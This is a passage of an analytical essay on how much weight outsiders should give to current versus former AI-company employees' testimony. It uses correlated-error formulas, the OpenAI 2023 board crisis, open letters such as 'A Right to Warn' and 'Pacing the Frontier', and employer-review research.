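Lopsided majorities give much more extreme results. Suppose 747 people say Altman was candid with his board, 13 say he was not, and each has only a 51% chance of being right. Each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 51 to 49, or about 1.04. The 13 cancel out 13 of the 747, leaving 734. If the witnesses are independent, their ratios multiply to more than five trillion to one. It would be absurd to be that sure of anyone's honesty because several hundred people made guesses barely better than a coin toss, and the mistake is treating those guesses as independent.

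At the other extreme, if all 747 repeat what one manager told them, they are right exactly as often as the manager is. Most workplaces are somewhere in between. People can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters in a secret ballot can't influence one another's votes, but they will tend to be wrong together if they have all seen the same misleading evidence.

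### The effective number of independent voices

A short formula gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as a larger group whose errors are correlated. Suppose *n* people each estimate the same quantity, with errors that average zero in the long run and have variance *v*. The average correlation between two people's errors is *r*. If *r* is 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and if *r* is 1, everyone makes the same error.

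The variance of the group's average estimate is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances, each equal to *v*, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, which average *rv*:

Variance of the average = [*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*] / *n*² = *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent voices:

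*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this problem for experts advising a decision maker and called the upper limits "remarkably low". However large the group, *m*, the number of independent voices it is worth, can never exceed 1 / *r*. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of 1,000 whose votes have a correlation (*r*) of 0.1, which is worth only about ten independent voters.

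*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) explains correlation between votes in terms of copying. If everyone sometimes copies a single opinion leader who is no more accurate than they are, the correlation between two people's votes is the square of the probability that each one copies. A correlation of 0.2 therefore corresponds to copying the leader about 45% of the time. The table applies the formula to the 747 people who signed the OpenAI letter and to a group of 13 dissenters, the same number as signed *A Right to Warn*.

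| Correlation (*r*) | How often each person copies the leader | 747 signatories count as | 13 dissenters count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 747 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 88 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 20 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2 | 2 |

Correlation reduces the effective number of voices proportionally much more in a large group than in a small one. At a correlation of 0.2, the signatories' advantage shrinks from 57:1 to about 5:4. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect, removes almost nine-tenths of the signatories' effective number but only about a tenth of the dissenters'.

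### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows *r* for OpenAI's staff. To measure it, a researcher would need the same people to answer many questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this with nine AI models from seven developers, each of which judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

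Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators doing such tasks would count as four to six independent people, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. These annotators presumably had no manager or share sale in common, so a figure of 0.2 for close colleagues does not look too high, although judging sentences is a very different task from judging a chief executive.

Professionals who work from the same material agree even more. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast its advertising pages. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. In studies of economic and sports forecasters it was above 0.8. These figures probably overstate *r* because they compare forecasts, not errors, and two excellent forecasters will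 agree simply because both are right.

The correlation may also differ between the two sides. If it is 0.2 among the signatories and 0.05 among the dissenters, the 747 count as five and the 13 as eight. If those values are swapped, the 747 count as 20 and the 13 as four. An outsider who doesn't know which group has the higher correlation can't tell which has the larger effective number.

Groups with the same correlations can also have very different chances of reaching a correct majority, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes. For example, suppose 747 people rely on a shared source, and each has an 80% chance of being right half the time and a 60% chance the rest of the time. The majority will almost never be wrong. Now suppose the source is misleading one time in ten, when each person has only a 40% chance of being right, and each has a 73% chance otherwise. The average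 accuracy is still about 70% and the correlation is still about 0.05, but the majority is now wrong about one time in ten, because the source can mislead most of the people who rely on it.

The formula assumes that people are trying to measure the same thing and that their errors cancel out in the long run. But a signature is not a numerical estimate, and an incentive that pushes everyone in the same direction produces an error that averaging cannot remove. Most signatories also weren't judging Altman's candour, so it would be wrong to say that five independent people had cleared him. The formula is more useful as a warning that the ratio of 747 to 13 greatly exaggerates the difference in evidence.

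### What colleagues have in common

Broomell and Budescu quote an earlier researcher who explained that experts agree because most have the same basic information, many have had similar training, and they discuss their views with one another. All of this is true of people at one company, who also share an employer.

In November 2023, all of OpenAI's staff had received Lightcap's memo, and most had presumably heard about the talks with the board from their managers. If either account was misleading, it misled hundreds of people at once. The share sale gave many of them the same reason to hope the accusations were baseless. They were also friends, and by Saturday night they could see one another's hearts on X. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research in which people made more similar predictions when they could see each other's, and the group could become less accurate.

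These influences would remain even if nobody felt pressure to sign. An engineer who had read the memo, listened to her manager and trusted her friends could sincerely conclude that the board had no case. If a colleague reached the same conclusion for the same reasons, the second opinion would add very little to the first. The experiments on repeated sources suggest that readers who see both names will often miss this.

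### Where Sutskever's memo came from

Dissenters' accounts can depend on one another just as much. For example, the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which excerpts his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025, shows that much of his memo to the board about Altman came from Murati.

Sutskever testified that the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots after he had discussed his concerns with them. He said he got "most or all" of the screenshots from Murati. They included texts between Altman and Brockman and a copy of Murati's own review of Altman. The memo also alleged that Y Combinator, the startup programme Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after a conversation with Lightcap, so the claim had passed through at least two people before it reached him. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Murati also told him why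 Brockman had supposedly left an earlier employer, and he did not ask Brockman about it.

Another passage accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about a safety board's review of the new model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, or to Diane Yoon, who according to the memo had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not approached the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge".

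The lawyer had an obvious interest in drawing out the second-hand parts of the memo, and the excerpts do not cover every allegation in it. At least one allegation came from Sutskever's own experience. He said Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also said he had since learned no facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

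At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The three witnesses had developed their views partly together, so their accounts were not fully independent. Sutskever said he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", Reuters reported. Toner testified that Sutskever confiding his concerns was a starting point for the board's decision, according to Fortune (2026). Some of what the directors believed had therefore come from Murati through Sutskever.

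Each of the three also reported something of their own. Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner's complaints about the launch of ChatGPT and the startup fund were about what the directors had not been told, and the directors knew that better than Murati did. The former OpenAI executives Dario and Daniela Amodei criticised Altman after leaving in 2020, according to Fortune (2025). Their experience of him predated the events of 2023, but they went on to found Anthropic, a direct competitor. These are several separate sources, but fewer than the number of people named.

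Former employees may also share friends, lawyers or a new employer. Many who worry about AI safety belong to a small community that has discussed the dangers for years. People who have learned there to expect companies to cut corners may all see the same ambiguous decision as proof. OpenAI's lawyer seemed to suggest something similar when she asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. She then asked about the funder's links to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection. Such ties are a reason to look for a common source, but they do not establish that Toner got any particular claim from one.

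### When the shared source is a good one

A view can be reliable even when everyone who holds it relies on the same source. Suppose one engineer ran a safety test and her account has a 95% chance of being right. If 200 colleagues believe and repeat it, their shared view also has a 95% chance of being right, while the majority view of 11 independent people who are each right 60% of the time has only a 75% chance. The dependent group is more reliable because its source is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the performance of a very large group is roughly "as good as the facts" its members share.

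This objection is correct, but it doesn't support the argument from numbers. The 200 colleagues are credible because of the engineer, and would be just as credible if there were only two of them. An outsider should therefore ask who the source is and how that person knows. The managers who told OpenAI's staff about the talks with the board had been present, but they also wanted one side to win. Murati worked closely with Altman and had messages documenting this, but she had grievances against him.

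People who repeat a claim can add some information if they could judge its source. Sutskever said he "fully believed" what Murati told him. He had worked with both her and Altman for years, so his trust in her is modest evidence that she was reliable. A new employee who had met neither of them would add almost nothing by repeating her account.

### What makes accounts more independent

One separate account can add more than many extra signatures. At a correlation of 0.2, adding 1,000 signatories to the original 747 would raise the effective number by less than 0.02. Adding one equally reliable witness whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it by 1. Broomell and Budescu describe a related result, that adding an expert who disagrees with the others more often can be better than adding the most accurate one available.

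The best sign that accounts are independent is that each person describes a different incident they saw first-hand. If one person says Altman misled her about a product review and another says he misled him about a promotion, neither could have got the story from the other. They may still share an opinion of him that affects how they interpret what happened. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote a joint letter, so its claim that former colleagues were afraid to speak counts for less than three separate reports would. But each also described what the company had told them about their own dismissal, and those were separate events.

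Documents help because their wording stays the same whoever passes them on. A screenshot of a message from Altman is evidence of what he wrote even if Murati supplied it and Sutskever forwarded it, but it does not show what she left out. A full record, or documents from someone on the other side of the dispute, would reduce that problem.

The timing of an account also affects how much it adds. Irving accused Altman of dishonesty in a post during the crisis, long before Murati or Sutskever testified, so he can't have taken his account from their testimony. By 2026, any witness could have read years of coverage. Sutskever said under oath in 2025 that he had discussed his deposition only with his lawyers and was unfamiliar with a long Wall Street Journal article about the firing. Others are therefore less likely to have shaped his answers, though his conversations with Murati in 2023 had already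 shaped the memo.

The directors could have got more independent accounts before they voted. The memo named Lightcap, Kwon and Yoon in connection with particular events, and recommended that the board talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had done so, and he did not recall discussing it with the directors.

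## Whether dissenters are unrepresentative

Witnesses who reached their views independently can still mislead an outsider if they are a poor sample of the people who know a company. The argument from numbers treats current staff as a fair sample, so a few critics among hundreds of contented colleagues look unrepresentative. People who call dissenters unrepresentative may mean that they are few, that they are a different kind of person from their colleagues, or that they are mistaken, and each claim needs its own evidence.

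### Few, different or mistaken

Public dissenters can be few without being unusual in their jobs or opinions. Suppose five of a company's 1,000 employees publicly object to a product launch. They may do the same work as their colleagues and hold an opinion that 300 others share privately. They may differ only in having spoken publicly, perhaps because they had savings or another job lined up.

Dissenters may be unrepresentative and still be right. Safety researchers at an AI company usually know more than their colleagues about how its models behave in tests, which makes their criticism more credible. But some also took the job because they already feared the technology, and that fear may lead them to read too much into an ambiguous decision. A critic's credibility therefore depends on how she differs from her colleagues and what she is claiming. If she says that managers skipped a test,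 her access to the test schedule matters more than her general pessimism about AI.

Critics can also be unusual because their employers value them highly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026), which summarises an Axios report, describes a small group of elite researchers with unusual influence over company policy, some of whom have publicly criticised their employers' decisions. Companies have competed for the most sought-after researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and often let them speak freely. These researchers are not typical employees, but that seems a weak reason to doubt their judgement about AI.

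### Choosing the denominator

The open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had 13 signatories. Four were current OpenAI employees, seven were former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signatories were all four current OpenAI employees and two of the seven former ones.

In *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*, Verma and Tiku called the signatories "a handful", which is accurate. Whether they were a small share of the relevant people depends on how many relevant people there were. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and more than 2,000 by late 2024, so its total in June 2024 was probably in between.

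Far fewer people worked on long-term safety, and their number was falling. Sutskever and Leike had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and VentureBeat noted that both had recently left. Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, told Fortune that summer that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the long-term risks of AGI, and that departures during 2024 had left about 16. These are a critic's estimates, and OpenAI might count more kinds of work as safety work.

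| Denominator | People | Four current signatories as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All OpenAI staff, late 2024 | More than 2,000 | Under 0.2% |
| All OpenAI staff, November 2023 | About 770 | 0.5% |
| Long-term safety staff, before the 2024 departures | About 30 | 13% |
| Long-term safety staff, after them | About 16 | 25% |

The last two rows assume that all four worked on long-term safety, which outsiders cannot check because the four were anonymous. If only one did, the share of the remaining safety staff falls to about 6%. The table therefore gives an upper limit for the safety staff, and that limit is much higher than a reader would expect from a handful of names among 2,000 people.

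The right group to compare dissenters with depends on their claim. All staff is a reasonable group for a claim about morale across the company. For a claim that OpenAI neglected research on long-term risks, the relevant people are those who did that research, managed it or decided how much computing power it got. Some of them are executives, so the group is wider than the safety team. It is also easy to make any critic look representative by choosing a very small group. An outsider should decide who was in a position to know before counting how many of them agree with the critic.

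The numerator must also cover the same group as the denominator. Seven of the 11 OpenAI signatories no longer worked there, so they should not be counted as a share of current staff. They should be counted as a share of everyone who had ever left OpenAI, or everyone who had ever left its safety teams, but there is no public count of either group. The 14 or so safety staff who left in 2024 are the wrong group because some signatories had left earlier, including Jacob Hilton in 2023.

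The number of people the organisers approached is also unknown. Thirteen signatures would show strong support among those who saw the letter if the organisers asked 15 people, but very little if they asked 500. Organisers who fear a leak will ask only colleagues they trust, which keeps the number of signatures low regardless of what other employees think.

The signatories also asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, set up an anonymous way to report such concerns, allow open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail. An employee could support all of this while thinking that OpenAI's models were safe, and another could think the models were dangerous but object to the last demand, which covers confidential information. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many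 people were worried about OpenAI's safety record, even before accounting for people who were afraid to sign.

### How leaving changes who speaks

Current and former staff can both give a misleading picture of the same workforce. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are critical of its safety record and 700 support it. Over a year, 30% of the critics and 8% of the supporters leave. The company loses 90 critics and 56 supporters, leaving 210 critics and 644 supporters.

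Suppose that among current employees, 2% of critics and 10% of supporters speak publicly. Among former employees, 20% of critics and 3% of supporters do. These rates are invented, but the pattern is plausible because criticism is riskier for people who still work at the company, and satisfied former employees have little reason to talk about the company.

| Group | Critics | Supporters | Critics' share |
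|---|---|---|---|
| Original staff | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Current staff | 210 | 644 | 25% |
| Former staff | 90 | 56 | 62% |
| Current staff who speak | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| Former staff who speak | 18 | 2 | 91% |

*Numbers of people are rounded. The shares use the unrounded numbers.*

Of the original staff, 30% were critics. But about 94% of the current employees who speak are favourable and 91% of the former employees who speak are critical, so a reader who trusted only one group would think that either almost nobody or almost everybody had concerns.

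The departure of critics explains only a small part of the favourable picture from current staff. Most critics stay, so departures lower their share of the workforce only from 30% to 25%. Their share of the current staff who speak is just 6%, because critics who stay are less likely to speak than their colleagues. Departures have a larger effect on the picture from former staff, because critics make up 62% of everyone who leaves, about twice their share of the original workforce.

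The effect on current staff grows if people keep leaving at the same rates. With no new recruits and nobody changing their mind, critics would be 20% of the workforce after two years and 16% after three. The effect can also be much stronger in a small team that loses many people at once. Suppose half of a 30-person safety team are critics, and 11 critics and three supporters leave. Critics are then four of the 16 who remain (25%) and 11 of the 14 who left (79%). The team's size before and after matches Kokotajlo's estimates for OpenAI, but the split between critics and supporters is invented.

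Combining the two groups of speakers does not reliably solve the problem. In the example, 25% of all speakers are critical, which is close to the true 30% only by luck. If 5% of current supporters spoke instead of 10%, the combined figure would be 40%. If the company organised a letter that most supporters signed, that figure would fall to a few per cent.

An outsider also cannot infer how many employees are critics from how many people speak publicly on each side. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 original employees were critics and they left at the same rate. If about 6% of the remaining critics and 60% of the departed ones spoke, and a slightly smaller share of supporters spoke, the public would hear from exactly the same number of people on each side as before.

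The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice behind this model in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses its most effective critics. One of his examples was Nigeria's railways, which could go on running badly because the customers most likely to protest had switched to lorries.

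Hirschman also pointed out that people cannot always escape an organisation's effects by leaving it. Someone can solve the problem of a bad car by no longer buying it, but a researcher who thinks an AI company endangers everyone will still feel endangered after resigning, and so has a reason to keep criticising it from outside. This would produce many critical former employees even if none of them resented how they left.

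Departures can be evidence even when nobody who leaves explains why. Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020), in *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns*, used CVs to track where ordinary employees of public companies were moving. These movements predicted unusual stock returns, and accounting data and surveys suggested that workers' decisions reflected what they knew about future earnings. A wave of departures from a safety team may likewise reveal something about the team. But people also leave for better pay or a new project, so it matters whether they are leaving faster than similar staff elsewhere.

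The model leaves out changes of mind. A dismissed employee may come to judge earlier events more harshly, and someone who resigned may exaggerate the company's faults to justify the decision. If ten of the 56 former supporters became critics after they left, critics would make up 68% of former staff instead of 62%. Staff who stay may likewise talk themselves into thinking well of the company to justify staying.

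Hiring changes the workforce too. OpenAI had about 10,500 staff by July 2026, according to LinkedIn. Even if nobody had left since November 2023, the 770 people who worked there then would be about 7% of that total. A large majority of current employees could therefore sincerely defend the company without having been there for the events its early critics describe.

### What employer reviews reveal

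The best data on current and former employees across many companies come from Glassdoor, a website where both groups anonymously rate employers from one to five stars. Former employees seem to be harsher. PeoplePath's blog post *The Surprising Impact Former Employees Have On Glassdoor Ratings* (2025) found that they gave lower ratings than current employees at every company it examined. PeoplePath sells software for managing relations with former employees, so it had a commercial reason to look for a gap, and its post is weak evidence of the gap's size.

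A gap between current and former employees' ratings does not show which group is more accurate. *Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared how well each group's ratings predicted stock prices, using about a million reviews from 2008 to 2016. Each quarter, it ranked companies by how much their average rating changed, then compared the stocks of the top fifth with those of the bottom fifth over the next three months.

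Green and colleagues found that stocks of companies with improving employee ratings did better by 0.88 percentage points a month, after adjusting for common influences on stock returns. The difference was also 0.88 points using only current employees' ratings, but 0.28 points using only former employees' ratings, which could easily have been chance. They had expected current employees' ratings to be more informative, because current employees are more likely to see recent changes in the business before investors do.

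This is some evidence for trusting current staff, but it is weaker than it looks, because a clear result for one group and an unclear result for the other do not establish that the groups differ. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.3 points for current employees and 0.45 for former ones. If the two estimates were independent, the 0.6-point gap would have a standard error of about 0.54, so it could also be chance. Later work with Glassdoor data has reported the opposite pattern, in which companies with falling ratings did better.

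*A new era of voluntary disclosure?* (Hales, Moon and Swenson, 2018) found a smaller difference between the groups. The study used about 158,000 Glassdoor reviews of 1,265 large American companies, in which reviewers were asked whether they expected the company's business to do better, worse or about the same. Current employees' answers helped predict sales, profits, write-downs and how far earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. Former employees' answers did too, but more weakly. Answers from people who had worked at a company for more than three years were often more informative than those from newer staff.

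Hales and colleagues concluded that reviewers were drawing on inside knowledge that goes out of date. Glassdoor does not record when a former employee left, so some reviewers may have left years ago. This is a good reason to prefer current staff's accounts of how a company is doing now, but it matters much less in a dispute about a past event. A researcher who attended a meeting in 2023 and resigned in 2024 can still report what happened there, though she may know little about how the company has behaved since she left.

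Several studies have linked employee reviews to corporate misconduct, which is closer to what dissenters at AI companies allege. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) identified words that employees used more often in reviews of companies that later broke the law. A measure based on these words predicted violations even after accounting for a company's size, performance, press coverage and past record, and it rose before whistleblowers complained. *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) covered 1.1 million ratings. Ratings from the year of a fraud and the year before it predicted enforcement by the US securities regulator, but ratings from the year after did not.

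Both studies show that ordinary employees' complaints often have some basis, but neither reported results for current and former employees separately, so they do not show which group is better at detecting misconduct. *What Do Employees Know?*, by Huang, Li and Markov (2019), found that employees' expectations predicted bad news more strongly than good news. If that holds at AI companies, outsiders should give more weight to a fall in staff confidence than to a rise.

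Employees' positions also matter. In *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Zhou and Makridis report that average ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations while financial misconduct was under way, mainly among older staff, those in the same state as the headquarters and those likely to be managers. After the company announced the misconduct, ratings fell by 0.32 standard deviations, with the largest falls among less educated and newer staff. While the misconduct was still secret, a poll of the whole workforce would have mixed a worried minority who had seen something with a contented majority who had not.

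People who review their employers are volunteers, like those who speak publicly about AI companies. Sockin and Sojourner (2020), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, found about twice as many positive reviews as negative ones, and found that people hid more about themselves when they were negative. When the same person wrote one- or two-star reviews of a current and a former employer, they were 3.2 percentage points more likely to leave out their job title in the review of the current one, and 4.1 points more likely to leave out their location. Reviewers at smaller companies, where a manager could more easily guess who had written a review, also hid more. Similarly, every current OpenAI employee who signed *Right to Warn* did so anonymously, while most former ones gave their names.

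It is less clear whether volunteering raises or lowers the average rating. Glassdoor makes people who read many reviews write one before they can continue, and Sockin and Sojourner note that these people give lower ratings than other reviewers. That suggests that unhappy employees are less likely to volunteer. But in an experiment, people who could choose whether to review their employer were more negative than people who had to. Chicago Booth's *Love It or Hate It?* reports that voluntary reviewers were 1 percentage point more likely to give one star and 4 points more likely to give five than people who reviewed in return for an incentive. People with strong feelings seem more likely to volunteer, and whether that raises or lowers the average may depend on the setting.

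### Letters from worried staff

A mass letter can support a departed colleague against the company. In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. About 2,700 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders signed *Standing with Dr. Timnit Gebru*, which called on managers to explain how they had rejected the paper and to commit to research integrity.

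More than three times as many employees signed that letter as signed OpenAI's in 2023. The 2,700 signatories were still only 2% of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had about 135,000 employees. That low share does not show that Google's staff sided with management, because most of those who didn't sign had probably never met Gebru or read the paper, and many may not have seen the letter. The number of signatures also does not establish who was right about how Gebru left, since few signatories had seen her exchanges with her managers. For that question, it is much better to measure support as a share of her own team.

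The largest recent letter about AI risk was *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company staff published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* that day has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By that evening, the AI researcher Andrew Trask had counted slightly more signatories and compared the numbers with LinkedIn's staff totals. Zvi reproduced Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

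| Company | Signatories | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn totals are rough because they depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. The Google figure is even less reliable, because its staff total appears to cover only DeepMind, while the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business. Alphabet has more than 180,000 employees, and the signatories would be about 0.1% of them. The share of DeepMind's staff who signed is below 1.9%, but nobody can calculate it exactly because the list often gives only "Google" as the employer.

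Only a small share of a company's staff may sign a letter even when its leaders share the letter's view. About 96% of the staff in the table had not signed, but the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The argument from numbers would still treat the signatories as a fringe that most of their colleagues disagreed with.

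Many employees who did not sign on the first day had just not got round to it. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories the next day, and the total was 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about the letter in early August. The number from OpenAI had grown from 330 to 394 by the time three dismissed safety researchers cited it in October. Zvi noted that the best-known researchers were much more likely to have signed than other staff, so the signatories were not a random sample of their companies.

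The signatories' leaders agreed with the letter, so signing it did not in itself make someone a dissenter. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names. Some may have wanted to avoid attention online or worried about a future employer, so their anonymity does not prove that they feared their managers. But it suggests that staff may be reluctant to put their names to a statement about AI risk even when the statement is company policy. They would presumably be more reluctant if it criticised the company.

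The signatories did not all hold the same view, and 70 of them left comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Joseph Krisciunas, also of OpenAI, called his endorsement "a bit" conflicted because he distrusted governments with powerful technology. Swante Scholz of Google came closest to dissent, writing that he worried his company was contributing to a dangerous race.

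People on the list have also moved easily between the groups that outsiders set against each other. Daniel Ziegler signed *A Right to Warn* as a former OpenAI employee and *Pacing the Frontier* as a current Anthropic employee. Neel Nanda, who had previously worked at Anthropic, signed both while working at Google DeepMind. Jasmine Wang signed the second letter as an OpenAI employee, about two months before the company dismissed her, and Jacob Coxon signed it while at Anthropic and later resigned. Someone could have classed Wang as a current employee in July and a disgruntled former one in October without learning anything about her views.

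Letters can also tell employees what their colleagues think. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging limits on military uses of AI, after Anthropic rejected terms the US Department of War wanted. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their claim that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". If staff do not know how common their views are before a letter appears, outsiders have very little basis for inferring staff opinion from the absence of letters.

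### What an anonymous survey could measure

An anonymous survey could estimate how many employees share a dissenter's view, because it would ask everyone the same question and record how many did not know. The signatures on a letter don't distinguish employees who disagree with it from those who never saw it. The survey should ask separately whether employees want the chief executive to stay and whether the company gave its testers enough time, since many may want the chief executive to stay without knowing whether the testers had enough time.

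Some people will not answer, but the possible error is easy to calculate. If 60% of staff respond and 20% of those are critical, critics make up between 12% and 52% of all staff, depending on what the non-respondents think. If 90% respond, the range narrows to between 18% and 28%. A letter gives a much wider range: if 4% of staff sign and all of them mean it, support among all staff could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

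A survey would be most useful if it broke down its results by what respondents had seen. It could ask whether they had worked on the model in question, attended the meetings where managers decided to release it, or only heard about the decision afterwards. If 10% of all staff thought managers had cut the tests short, but 60% of the testers did, the dissenters would be unrepresentative of the company but typical of the people who ran the tests. An outside organisation would have to hold the answers, because a manager could probably identify individuals in a team of 16. It might also have to combine the results of several small teams before publishing them.

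A survey that followed the same people over time could also show whether former staff are more critical because critics tend to leave or because people change their minds. The organisation would survey all staff once a year and ask leavers the same questions six months after they left. If most critical leavers had already been critical as employees, resentment over how they left could not explain their views. If most had been satisfied until the company dismissed them, an outsider would have more reason to suspect a grievance, though some might have learned something new just before they left.

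## Current staff who dispute a departed colleague's account

The fourth premise of the argument from numbers is that current staff could have seen what the dissenters describe. Employees who could not have seen it can still defend the company in public, and readers may take any favourable comment as a rebuttal. Whether it is one depends on what the employee claimed.

Suppose a former employee says that managers released a model before the safety team had finished testing it. A current employee might contradict this by replying that the team had finished, and if that is true, the critic is wrong. Other replies defend the company without contradicting the critic. One employee might explain that the unfinished test only repeated an earlier one, which adds context but concedes the fact. Another might say that her own team always got the time it needed, which reports a different experience, or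 that a competitor runs no such tests.

### Denials, context, other experiences and worse rivals

At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, directly contradicted Elon Musk's account of a staff meeting. When Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, he explained his departure to the whole staff, and Achiam, then a junior safety researcher, challenged him. Musk testified that he had never called anyone a jackass, though he might have said something like "don't be a jackass". Achiam testified that Musk had "snapped and called me a jackass". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) puts attendance at 50 or 60 people.

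Both men were describing the same remark, and both were present when it was made, so at least one of them is wrong. Anyone else in the room could help decide which. At the next meeting, Dario Amodei gave Achiam a trophy of half a donkey, with an inscription about never ceasing to be a jackass for safety. Lopatto thought the trophy made Musk look like a liar, but it is weak evidence for either version, because colleagues might have made the same joke if Musk had said "don't be a jackass" in front of the whole company.

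A flat denial is useful because evidence can prove it wrong. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told The New York Times that Microsoft had not used OpenAI's GPT-4 model in tests of its Bing search engine in India. Madhyamam reports that the company later confirmed it had. As a spokesman, Shaw presumably relied on what colleagues told him.

Context is harder to assess because it can be accurate without resolving the complaint. After Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020, Jeff Dean, who then led the company's AI research, emailed staff his account and later made it public. He wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted their paper for internal review a day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that the paper left out relevant research. Both points would help explain why managers objected to the paper, but they don't settle whether Gebru resigned or Google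 fired her.

OpenAI gave similar context when critics said it had rushed the safety tests on its GPT-4o model in 2024. An unnamed representative said that the testing team had done practice runs in the weeks before the launch and had scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The representative added that if the tests had found anything alarming, the company would have released an earlier version that the team had already tested. These details make carelessness less likely, but the company largely agreed with the critics' main complaint, which was about time. According to the Sun Journal, the representative also said that OpenAI had warned its safety advisers they would have limited time to analyse the results, and a colleague said the company would allow more time in future.

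Altman's testimony about his former directors also added context more than it denied their account. He said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He was disputing a claim about his motive. Even if he was right, a director could still be right that he had told the board something untrue.

A current employee's different experience matters more when the critic's claim is more general. When Dean wrote that reviewers had faulted Gebru's paper for leaving out research, Nicolas Le Roux, who still worked at Google as a researcher in Montreal, replied on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. His experience supported Gebru because it was direct evidence that Google had not applied its rules to everyone, though it did not show that Dean was wrong about the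 rules. If Gebru had complained only about one meeting with her managers, Le Roux's experience would have been irrelevant.

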